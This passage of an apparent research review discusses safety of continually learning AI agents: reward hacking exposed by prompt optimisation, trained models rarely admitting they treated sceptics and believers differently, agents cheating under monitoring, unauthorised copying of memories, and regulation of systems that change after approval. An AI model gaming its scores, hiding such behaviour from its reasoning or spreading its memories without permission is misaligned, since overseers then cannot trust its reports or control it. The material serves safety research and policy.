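For the second task, the optimiser wrote instructions telling the executor to look through its memories of each user, debunk the beliefs of sceptics and confirm those of believers. A model trained with reinforcement learning on the same scores very rarely mentioned in its reasoning that it treated the two groups differently. In all three tasks, instructions that caused frequent hacking usually described the hacking, and did so more consistently than the trained models' reasoning.

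Biddulph and Carroll then had another model delete the bad instructions and keep the rest. The executor hacked less and generally did better at what the researchers actually wanted. But the other model sometimes missed a bad instruction. In the task with hints, some hints took the form of a fake grading program. An instruction that only described the executor as a "logic engine" working with a grading script made it copy the program's answer more often. The method can also miss a hack that the executor already uses without being told, because the optimiser doesn't have to write it down.

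In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions scored as well as reinforcement learning. Both cheating and good work raised the scores, so part of this gap may only reflect that the trained models cheated better. The gap narrowed when the optimiser was given examples of a trained model's answers. A commenter on the post suggested comparing the internal activity of the trained model with that of the executor to find out what the instructions had missed.

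### Can text keep up with weights?

Other experiments are more favourable to text. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that their method beat GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, by an average of six percentage points across six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. Harrington and colleagues had more mixed results with GEPA.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1p1*, offer a way to make sense of these differences. Scores vary partly because some instructions are better than others, and partly because a model gives different answers to the same instructions. If $R$ is the score and $s$ the set of instructions, then

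$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\operatorname{Var}(R \mid s)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid s]\big).$$

The first term is the noise between answers, and the second is the difference between instructions. An optimiser can learn little when the noise is large relative to the difference. If one set of instructions succeeds 70% of the time and another 50%, about 70 attempts with each will usually show which is better. If the rates are 52% and 50%, it takes about 7,700 attempts with each. This may be why GEPA did badly at predicting share prices, where even excellent instructions would probably help only slightly.

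Text therefore seems most likely to compete with weight updates when a lesson can be written as a clear instruction. Subramani and Arike suggest using prompt optimisation for the updates that matter most for safety and reinforcement learning for the rest. For example, a company could keep its rules about who may approve payments in text, while its agent became a better programmer through weight updates. But if both kinds of learning use the same flawed scores, weight updates can teach the agent the same trick that someone has just deleted from the instructions, so the developer has to fix the scoring as well.

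They also propose a design in which one model learns freely through its weights but can only write short, general instructions for the release snapshot, which does the work. The length limit would restrict how much the learner could influence the result. They are unsure whether this is feasible, and running two models could be very expensive.

### Making learning agents arrive sooner

Work on safer learning can also speed up AI progress overall. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, made chatbots safe and steerable enough for the general public, but it probably also sped up progress towards dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's o1 model, released in 2024, helped to establish written reasoning that people can monitor, with a similar side effect. Subramani and Arike give both examples and concede that the net effect of any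 one project is hard to predict. They ask researchers to explain why a project won't speed up overall progress, or why the benefit justifies the speed-up.

*Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* gives a general reason to expect this side effect. When company leaders can see a safety problem, they may delay a product until someone solves it, so solving it brings the release forward. The essay recommends drawing attention to problems that decision makers overlook. For continual learning, a tool for finding and deleting bad lessons would make companies less worried that users might corrupt their models. That would be good if the tool worked well, but one that caught only the obvious cases might persuade a company to release an agent it should have held back.

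Any acceleration will happen even if the attempt to influence companies fails. Agents can use a better note-taking method as soon as someone publishes it. If companies later move to weight updates, they will keep the customers and revenue they gained from the better notes but lose most of the safety benefit.

### Measuring how readable a method is

Subramani and Arike also propose a benchmark that would measure both how well a learning method works and how interpretable it is. Researchers find it easier to improve things they can measure, and a company might hesitate to adopt a method that works slightly better if everyone could see that it was much harder to interpret.

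They worry that their own idea, a benchmark, could distract people with small differences between methods that are all fairly readable. The differences that matter most may be large ones, such as the step from text to weights that store memories in simple structures, or from simple structures to more tangled ones.

A benchmark based on prediction might reduce this problem. Reviewers would inspect whatever a method makes available, such as notes, logs or a comparison of weights, and then predict how the agent will respond to new requests. If they were right 55% of the time with no access, 57% with the tools for examining weights and 80% with notes, the advantage of notes would be hard to overlook. Companies could still game the benchmark by training agents to write notes that explain little beyond the kinds of behaviour it covers.

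Any test of how well agents learn can also become a target for capability work. Safety researchers can use the results to judge how close effective continual learning is, but companies can also use them to choose which methods to develop further. The readability half of the benchmark carries less of this risk, so safety researchers could build only that half and use existing tests to measure effectiveness.

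### Text is easier to copy

Text memory also makes it easier for an agent to spread what it has learned without permission. At the sizes used earlier, 500 notes take up half a megabyte and could be sent over a 100-megabit-per-second connection in a fraction of a second, while a model with a trillion weights would take about 44 hours. Tablan and colleagues found that notes can also be useful to a different company's model. Adele Lopez has described chatbot personas that persuaded users to share "seed prompts", short texts that help other people bring up the same persona.

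*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* acknowledges this drawback but treats the spread of values through opaque shared memories as the greater concern. That seems right, since a developer can at least search its own systems for copied text. Small weight updates wouldn't offer much protection either. A 100-megabyte adapter would take eight seconds to send over the same connection, although it would work only with the model it was trained for.

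### A bet on one outcome

A regression suite is useful whether agents learn through notes or through batched weight updates, but an attempt to influence the design is useful only if it changes what companies build. It would achieve little if companies were going to choose text anyway, or if weight updates turned out to be so much better that no company would do without them. Both views have supporters. According to *Perspectives on continual learning*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz predicted in February 2026 that skills and context would be "plenty good enough". Steven Byrnes argues that open-ended learning is impossible without weight updates.

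If the influence succeeds, every tool that needs readable memory becomes more valuable. In the earlier invented example, a memory reader gained 1.6 in expected value when the probability that agents learn through weights fell from 0.5 to 0.3. A campaign with a 10% chance of causing that fall would add 0.16. That is very little for one tool, but filters for harmful notes and tools for editing them would also gain value at every company that used them. Tools for comparing weights would lose value. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of a less dangerous design, which may be the largest.

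Some of this work would be useful under either design. Biddulph and Carroll suggest using prompt optimisation to find flaws in a reward before anyone trains a model on it. If Cursor had tried this with Composer's reward, the optimiser might have produced an instruction to ask a question whenever an edit looked risky. Cursor could then have fixed the reward before its users saw the number of edits fall.

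## Do laws and company policies allow for systems that change after approval?

American medical device rules and the EU's AI Act both let a system keep learning after approval if its maker described the changes in advance. But rules for the largest general-purpose models mostly require a new review when a developer releases a new model or substantially changes an old one. One saved note or small weight update would rarely count as a substantial change, even if thousands together made an agent unsafe. Like monitors and test suites, rules are safety preparations that can depend on something true only of today's systems.

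### How medical regulators prepared

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI medical devices before companies can sell them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA noted that the AI devices it had cleared were typically "locked", and it proposed predetermined change control plans as a way to let them change. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The FDA published final guidance on them two years later and a new edition in August 2025.

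The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The device's maker lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The second part must cover the data, the retraining method, the tests and their pass marks, and how the maker will release updates and tell users about them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. If it departs from the plan, selling the device may become illegal.

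A plan can include automatic updates, which the FDA calls "continuous learning", and updates that differ between hospitals. But the agency wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, and these changes must not alter the device's intended use.

Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, has been through this process. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original, on patients whose data was not used to train it. It also had to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. A regression suite needs the same two comparisons, one with the release snapshot and one with the version in use.

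### Few devices learn in use

Companies have hardly used this option. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found reports of retraining on new data for only six of 416 AI devices. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes later research in which 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a change control plan. Neither figure counts devices that learn in use, since a plan may cover only occasional retraining by staff, but there are probably very few such devices. *Who moved my scan?* describes makers switching off learning at deployment to avoid a new FDA review. In China, the regulator doesn't allow devices to learn in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*.

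Locking a device after approval can leave it performing poorly at new hospitals. Wu and colleagues trained a model to spot collapsed lungs on X-rays from a Maryland hospital. On X-rays from a Boston hospital, it scored 0.645, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Training it on 5,000 Boston X-rays raised that score to 0.883 but lowered its Maryland score from 0.835 to 0.691, so giving both hospitals the same update would have made the device less accurate in Maryland. Each hospital could use its own version, but the regulator would then have two devices to check.

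This history supports starting early. More than five years passed between the discussion paper and the final guidance, while a software company can add learning to an agent in a single release. But few companies took the legal route once it was available, and the reasons are unclear. Wu and colleagues suspect that makers earn more by advertising new features than by retraining old models. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) say in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that in Europe, the cost and paperwork of reassessment often lead makers to sell static models. If they are right, rules can influence which design companies build, even if regulators don't intend it.

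The FDA's approach would be hard to apply to general-purpose agents. A device that looks for collapsed lungs has one job, and doctors can establish the right answer, but an agent may do thousands of jobs, many without a right answer, and its maker can't list in advance what it will learn. Freyer and colleagues say that in medicine, too, change control plans don't accommodate open-ended learning. The FDA can also keep a device off the market, whereas general-purpose agents don't need approval from any American agency before release. Even the FDA doesn't appear to have authorised a device based on generative AI by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

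### The EU's exemption for planned learning

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those companies use to select job applicants. Under *Article 43*, such a system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes a system makes by learning don't count if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. Colorado's 2024 AI law, which the legislature later postponed, included a similar exemption.

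This rule doesn't depend on where the learning happens. *Recital 128*, in the same copy, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits saved notes as well as weight updates. Suppose a hiring assistant saves a note that applicants with career gaps tend to leave early, then begins rejecting parents who are returning to work. If the provider hadn't planned for this, that one note could count as a substantial modification. A nightly weight update that only taught the assistant new job titles would not count as one.

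But the provider can't know that the rule applies until it notices the effect. The exemption's scope depends on how precisely the provider must describe its planned changes. The exemption might cover the note about career gaps if "adapts to recruiters' preferences" is enough, but it will cover very little of what an open-ended agent learns if the provider has to list each change.

Article 15 adds a duty that applies from the design stage. Providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must reduce the risk of "biased outputs influencing input for future operations", which the Act calls feedback loops. The hiring assistant could create one if it learned only from the people it had recommended, because it would never find out how the rejected applicants would have done. This duty also applies whether the system stores what it learns in notes or in its weights.

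None of this applies yet. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the EU has delayed its high-risk rules until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and until August 2028 for medical devices. Even then, many agents, including most coding assistants, will fall outside the high-risk category.

### Rules for the largest models

The table covers one law, one voluntary code and two company policies for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can follow the EU code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies revise their policies often, and Anthropic has since replaced the one in the table.

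| Rule | What prompts a new report or evaluation | One saved note | One small weight update |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models (2025) | A material change in capabilities or propensities, among other triggers | Almost never | Rarely |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | No, because the model is the same | Only if the developer considers it substantial |
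| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | A significant new feature, or an update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability | Almost never | Rarely |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2024) | A fourfold rise in effective computing power, or six months of accumulated improvements | Not by itself | Not by itself |

Turning on continual learning might count as a significant new feature under OpenAI's policy, but that would prompt one evaluation, not a series. The policy also focuses mainly on new capabilities. The customer-service agent that learned to grant unreasonable refunds had always been able to grant them, so a search for new capabilities would have missed the change.

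In California, the largest developers must publish how they decide whether a modification is substantial. They can adapt the test to their own designs, but they can also choose a convenient one. A developer that compared each version only with the previous one might never find a substantial change, even if small changes added up to one, just as a regression suite can miss slow drift.

Lawmakers also use computing power to decide which models to regulate. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, warns that this will become a less reliable guide to what a model can do if it keeps gaining abilities after release. Under the Californian law, a frontier model is one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning by the developer. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a trillion-weight model that learned from five billion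 tokens every five hours would use

$$6 \times 10^{12} \times 5 \times 10^{9} = 3 \times 10^{22}$$

operations per update. If its original training took $5 \times 10^{25}$, it would cross the threshold after about 1,670 updates, or a little over eleven months. Nothing about its behaviour need change that day. An agent that learned just as much through notes would never cross it.

### Limits, logs, certificates and expiry dates

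The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests several ways to regulate systems that keep changing, including a legal limit on drift. A limit on weight changes would exempt every agent that learns through notes, so lawmakers would do better to limit changes in behaviour. However, no existing measure of drift reliably separates harmful changes from useful ones.

A limit based on test results would also need a minimum test size. China's device regulator treats retraining on new data as a major change if performance differs by a statistically significant amount from the last registered version, and a small enough test will rarely detect one.

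Mandatory update logs would be easier to introduce, and they would let a regulator check whether a company had followed its own change plan. But they wouldn't prevent harm, and they would be much less informative when an agent learns by changing its weights.

Under continuous certification, regulators would watch a system's behaviour as it changed instead of approving it once. The Oxford Martin piece says auditors would need lasting access to the system's training data, updates and current weights. That seems feasible for one shared model. If each user had a separate learner, it would mean monitoring millions of private systems, which Wilf-Townsend warns could raise serious privacy concerns.

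Giving evaluations an expiry date is the simplest of these remedies because it works without anyone having to detect a change. Anthropic's 2024 policy partly did this, with a limit of six months of improvements. The company measured the improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate their effect.

But calendar time works badly for some learning agents. An agent that updates every five hours would update 432 times in 90 days. If each update added 0.01 percentage points to its failure rate, the rate would rise from 0.5% to nearly 5% before the evaluation expired. A rule could instead set the expiry at 90 days or a certain number of updates, whichever came first. The number of updates would have to differ between designs, since an agent may write dozens of notes a day. Expiry dates work well with a limit on behaviour, which could require an earlier evaluation if the agent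 changed quickly.

### The burden on harmless personalisation

Most of what agents learn about people is trivial. If an AI maths tutor notes that a pupil likes examples about football, a new safety assessment would waste money. Strict rules could lead companies to stop their agents learning about users, much as medical device makers switch off learning. Users would lose a useful feature, and small companies might find the paperwork hardest to afford.

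Regulators could exempt certain kinds of learning in advance, as the FDA does with planned changes. Notes about a user's tastes, language or file formats could take effect freely, while changes to what the agent may pay for, reveal or refuse would need a check. But harmless-looking lessons can have harmful effects, as the decluttering advice did in the experiments by Mao and colleagues. So the exemption should excuse companies from reviewing each note, but not from regularly testing agents with their real memories loaded.

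### Who is liable for what an agent learns?

Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use then teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change without intending it, and probably knows the least of the three about how to prevent it. Today AI companies understand their models best and control what the models can do, which makes them the obvious targets for regulation. Continual learning would give some of that control to users, most of whom have far less expertise.

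A lawyer writing in Mint argues that developers should have to build safeguards that survive continual learning, but that their liability should then end "at the meter", as an electricity company's does. Whoever deploys the model would be strictly liable for any harm from what it learned, whatever precautions they took. This would discourage careless use, and a law firm or hospital that chose to train a model on its own work might be able to bear the risk.

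The comparison with electricity is weak in one respect, because an electricity company doesn't design the wiring in its customers' homes, while an AI developer usually designs the process by which its model learns. If an agent learns from customer ratings that refunds are always a good idea, the shop using it may have been unable to inspect or change that process. It seems fairer to hold the developer responsible for flaws in how the agent learns, and the shop responsible for what it deliberately teaches the agent and for ignoring obvious warnings. Courts could divide responsibility this way only if someone had kept a record of what the agent learned and from whom.

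## Is it worth preparing before the capability exists?

The simplest argument for preparing early is that logs and snapshots have to be in place before anything goes wrong, or a court will have no record to consult. Most other preparations could wait until people know how agents will learn and have better tools. Some early work still seems worthwhile, but the case is much stronger for keeping records and testing today's memory-using agents than for building tools that suit one future design. People who disagree about this mostly have different expectations about how soon the capability will arrive, what form it will take and who will do the safety work.

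### How soon, and in what form?

A small 2026 survey of AI safety researchers found little agreement. Ten people replied, and one asked the organisers not to publish their answers. The others included several students, as well as staff at METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI risks. The organisers call the survey fairly low-effort, and respondents could skip questions.

Five of the seven who answered gave continual-learning agents less than a 50% chance of becoming widespread within three years. Four of six gave more than a 50% chance that the first transformative AIs would be such agents. (The survey counted an AI as transformative if it could do the tasks that make up most full-time jobs, or those that account for more than half of all wages.) These answers are compatible, since someone might expect both widespread continual-learning agents and transformative AI to arrive in ten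 years. Answers to each of the three forecasting questions spanned 70 percentage points, and replacing two respondents could have reversed either majority.

All respondents who were asked thought clarifying the concepts would be valuable, though people who agree to answer a long survey on a subject probably already think it deserves more thought. Most doubted that researchers could speed up safer designs without helping AI capabilities at least as much. The organisers have since changed their proposals for speeding up safer designs, so these doubts may not apply to the new ones.

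Some of the disagreement may be about definitions. Two comments objected that the survey's definition seemed to require weight updates. One person gave a 40% chance of widespread agents but would have said 65% if the question had counted working prototypes held back by cost, reliability or security.

Public forecasts vary just as much, and a few can already be compared with events.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Position in late November 2026 |
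|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 | The leading model's weights change daily by early 2027 | Cursor updates Composer more often than that, but no developer has released a frontier model that learns this way |
| Dwarkesh Patel, June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 that AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | Open |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, June 2025 | Even odds of the same thing by the end of 2028 | Open |
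| Andrej Karpathy, October 2025 | About a decade to fix agents' main weaknesses, including this one | Open |
| Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, December 2025 | Probably solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 | No public sign of it, with a month left |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, February 2026 | Skills and context will be enough, and this will be clear within the year | Most products learn this way, but experiments disagree about whether it is enough |

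Douglas's forecast looks wrong unless Anthropic has something it hasn't released. Mowshowitz's is harder to score because he didn't define "enough".

Kokotajlo's reasoning matters more for preparation than the date he predicts. He expects AI research to accelerate once AI systems can program better than any person, and flexible on-the-job learning to follow within the same year. If he is right, people who extrapolate from today's slow progress will get very little warning.

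### Practising on today's agents

Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to start testing now, with agents that learn in context or through notes. They argue that developers need evidence from such agents before they can choose designs whose behavior evaluators can predict. A late start would therefore delay both the tests and the safer designs.

Events since their paper came out in May 2026 partly support them. In their trading benchmark, Lin and colleagues found that tests run before an update were a poor guide to later results. It is much better to learn this now than after companies rely on such tests. But researchers produced that benchmark and SEABench within months, which suggests that this kind of expertise doesn't always take years to develop.

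Fazl Barez, who wrote the piece for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also wants people to build tools before they need them. In January 2026 he thought continual learning at scale in leading models was still "pretty far" off by the standards of AI, and he saw the delay as time to prepare. But he counts only weight changes as continual learning, and practising on agents that write notes would do little to produce the tools he wants for checking a model's internals after each update. Barez also co-wrote the paper by Pacchiardi and colleagues, so the two endorsements are not independent.

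The main risk of starting early is that the lessons won't carry over to another design. Even with the same design, a problem can shrink before anyone finishes a remedy. For example, GPT-6 Sol did far better than GPT-5.5 on the sycophancy test by Mao and colleagues, so a team that had spent a year on a remedy for GPT-5.5 might have wasted much of its effort. Building the test would still have been useful, because it is how we know that the newer model does better.

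### Clarifying the question first

The survey's organisers concede that the development of continual learning may be too hard to predict for anyone to find good projects now. They propose some anyway, but one response to this uncertainty is to work on concepts and forecasts first.

Barez's two publications show why this might help. One says that continual learning in leading models is a long way off, and the other counts memory features already in wide use as continual learning. Both can be right, because they define the term differently. But a company trying to work out how long it has to prepare could conclude from the first that it has years and from the second that it has no time.

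Better definitions would let forecasters ask more useful questions. For example, will agents learn reliably from months of work before AI systems can do most AI research, or after? Would good text memory speed up the development of weight updates, or make them less necessary?

Experiments can also help clarify the concepts. To study whether agents revise their goals, researchers could train a model to pursue one goal in some settings and a conflicting goal in others, then see what it does when both apply. They could also ask a model to suggest changes to a written set of principles, give the revised version to a fresh copy of the model, and repeat until a copy suggests no changes. If some principles regularly remained and others disappeared, developers would have a better idea of which ones might last in an agent that reflects on its values, however it stores what it learns.

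This work takes few resources, but a clear account of the possible routes to continual learning would also help people trying to build it. Some questions may be impossible to answer by reasoning alone, because the answers depend on which method turns out to work best, and nobody knows that yet.

### Waiting for better information

Work done early can easily address the wrong problem. Toby Ord calls this nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, so early researchers may choose the wrong risk, tackle the wrong part of it or do something that others would have done anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

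However, Ord was writing about human-level AI, which the experts he cites expected in about 25 to 35 years. Continual learning may be only a few years away, and its simpler forms already exist, so the discount for nearsightedness should be much smaller.

Ord also lists kinds of work that are better done early: finding out whether the current direction is right, building lasting skills, and recruiting people or raising money. The first is the reason to clarify concepts early, and the second is much of the reason to practise on today's agents. Long chains of research steps also need an early start, because adding people doesn't speed them up much. For example, following an agent through six months of real work takes six months however many researchers are watching. But Ord was least sure about this factor, and the business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

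Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody can predict precisely when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters even more for how people divide the work than for what each person does. Some teams could prepare for learning agents that arrive next year while others do work that would take five years to become useful.

The danger of waiting too long is known as Collingridge's dilemma. David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that people know too little about a technology's harms while it is still easy to control, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

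Collingridge's answer was to keep decisions easy to correct, which doesn't require good forecasts. His recommendations included keeping several technical options open and making a technology's performance less sensitive to mistakes. According to Genus and Stirling, a system of many small units leaves more options open than one that depends on a few large ones. For learning agents, this favours snapshots, separate modules for different customers and a switch that turns learning off during tests. A developer can easily build such a switch into a new system, but adding one might be awkward once thousands of businesses depend on an agent that never stops learning. The same reasoning supports building a specialised tool much less if the design it serves may never appear.

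### Leaving the work to AI

A newer argument for waiting is that AI may soon do most of the research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that would make small open models safer. The study covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed methods, and could train the model for about 30 minutes per method on a single chip.

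The score measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one a method closes. If $s_0$ is the original model's score on a benchmark, $s$ is its score after training and 1 is perfect, then

$$c = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}.$$

A rise from 0.4 to 0.85 closes 75% of the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of $c$ over three to five benchmarks, so they couldn't neglect any of them. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, its ordinary average would be 60% but its geometric mean would be zero.

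The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents never saw, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while the human ideas closed 20%.

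That comparison is biased in the agents' favor, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Still, an agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Eight hours of a researcher's time costs as much as 300 agent hours, not counting the chips used for training.

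In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This gives some hope that today's models can help align their successors.

But people had chosen the failures and the benchmarks. The agents are good at improving what people can already measure, and continual learning lacks good measurements. Someone who expects AI to do most of the later work therefore has a reason to build tests now, so that the agents have scores to improve.

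Anthropic also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A fix that wore off after a month of ordinary work would be of little use in a learning agent. The agents also needed watching, since a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

These automated researchers were themselves continual learners to a modest degree. Each attempt began in a fresh session, but the agent kept a memory file of what it had tried and how well that had worked. If such agents are to do the later safety work, people need good ways to check their memories before that work begins. If AI can speed up safety research, it can probably speed up the development of continual learning too, so waiting works only if the safety research gets far enough before continual learning arrives.

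### What if notes are enough?

Several forecasters think agents will learn mainly through files and longer context windows. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted in Transformer, expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Mowshowitz points out that developers release better models every few months. A company that trained its lessons into a model's weights would have to repeat the training for each release or stay one model behind, whereas the new model could use existing notes immediately.

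The writer Dean Ball describes how Claude Opus 4.6 remembered a data-processing problem from an unrelated project two months earlier and accounted for it in a new one. A software engineer would pick up that kind of knowledge over weeks on the job. Ball doesn't think a breakthrough is needed to explain how the model did this.

Frozen weights also have commercial advantages. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, the IBM architect Gabe Goodhart says that AI companies rely on them to build trust, because customers expect something that worked yesterday to work today. A model that behaved differently for each user would create security and consistency problems.

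Although these forecasts are only about design, someone could reasonably infer from them that safety would need little new work. If the weights never change after release, the original test results still apply to the model, and people can read everything it has learned since.

The experiments with memory count against that inference. Zhao and colleagues found that memories of harmless work made even models with frozen weights less safe. If the forecasters are right, developers can skip the tools for weights, but they still need to screen notes and test agents with their real memories loaded. One survey respondent suspects that AI companies' internal agents already share a lot of what they learn through code and skill files, which would mean this work is overdue.

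The forecasters could also be wrong. Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that an agent can't practise skills such as building a company or winning court cases thousands of times in a simulator, and that the useful experience comes from real work. He also thinks an ever-growing store of context can't hold the lessons from millions of users. He estimates that AI companies use 30% to 50% of their computing to serve customers, and says this computing currently does almost nothing to improve the models.

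Patel makes a good case that companies would want this kind of learning, but that doesn't show they can make it work. They could also get much of the benefit by collecting lessons from users and training the next version on them, as Cursor does. That would change the weights while leaving time for testing between versions.

Preparation also takes researchers away from other problems. Mowshowitz thinks language models would have a transformational impact even if they never learned continually. If so, researchers who spend years on this one capability may neglect more urgent risks from models that already exist.

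### Learners that outgrow the tools

Byrnes objects that the tools will fail when they matter most. He expects future AI to work more like the brain. In his view, about 90% of the brain starts out with no useful knowledge and learns from experience. A smaller built-in part guides the learning, for example by making babies curious. Such an AI would learn in the same way throughout its life, so it would have no separate period of deployment. Byrnes thinks AI of this kind is much more likely than not to exist some day.

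Regression suites and frozen judges would fall further and further behind a learner like that, but this doesn't make them pointless today. An AI that does an office job may not need the open-ended learning Byrnes has in mind, and language model agents are already in use. His argument does imply a risk in preparing early, though. A company that had relied on regression suites and frozen judges for years might go on trusting them after switching to a system they don't work for, whereas it might have been more careful if it had no tools.

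### What would companies build anyway?

Early work by safety researchers adds little if companies would soon have done it for their own reasons. Companies probably will build some of these tools. An agent that forgets how to do its job loses customers, so Cursor tests each version of Composer before release, and OpenAI restored an older GPT-4o when an update went wrong. Datawizz (2026), which sells software for training specialised models, already advertises quality checks, drift monitoring and gradual rollouts for models that learn from use. This is marketing, but it suggests that customers want these features.

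Commercial tests tend to measure what customers notice. In Datawizz's example of a support agent, a reopened ticket counts as a bad outcome. A customer who has received an unreasonable refund has no reason to reopen the ticket, so the refund would count as a success by that measure. Similarly, a trial with real users did not reveal the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

Developers add some safety tests only after something has gone wrong. In its review of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says that its audits before release hadn't warned it of misalignment as severe as the incidents showed. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, including a badly configured hacking exercise that the model can't solve within the rules.

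Pacchiardi and colleagues expect market pressure and concern for reputation to "motivate some, but not all" developers to choose designs that evaluators can predict and to build in controls. These incentives are probably stronger for some tools than for others. Companies need snapshots to recover from failed updates, but they have less reason to keep a detailed log that could help a customer sue them, or to publish a test that makes their own agent look bad. Outside researchers can therefore contribute most by testing for harms that customers don't notice and measuring how often ordinary work makes agents less safe.

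### What would change people's minds?

The case for practising on today's agents depends on how much of the work carries over to other designs. Researchers could check this by trying tests and monitors developed for note-taking agents on a model that learns through its weights. If a team starting without them could catch as many harmful updates after a few weeks' work, starting early would have made little difference.

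People who want to clarify concepts first expect clearer questions to produce better forecasts. A larger survey next year could test this if it defined whether notes count as continual learning. If the typical gap between forecasts didn't narrow, more conceptual work would be harder to justify.

The case for waiting depends mainly on whether AI will learn to do safety research before it learns to build continual learners. That case would look much stronger if automated researchers found an unknown failure without a human-made benchmark, and their fix still worked after months of further training. It would look much weaker if AI systems designed an agent that learns by updating its weights, and a company released it before safety researchers could test it.

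Companies could settle much of the argument about notes with data they already have. They could test several thousand agents that had worked for six months, first with their memories switched on and then with them off. If harmful behaviour were equally rare in both cases, ordinary tests of the frozen model might be nearly enough. A frontier model whose weights were updated by learning from its users would be evidence against the forecast that learning will stay in files.

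Byrnes's objection would apply to fewer products if agents limited to notes or nightly updates could do months-long jobs as well as any less restricted learner. But if a system that learned almost everything from its own experience overtook the best language models, most tools people are building for today's agents would be designed for the wrong kind of AI.
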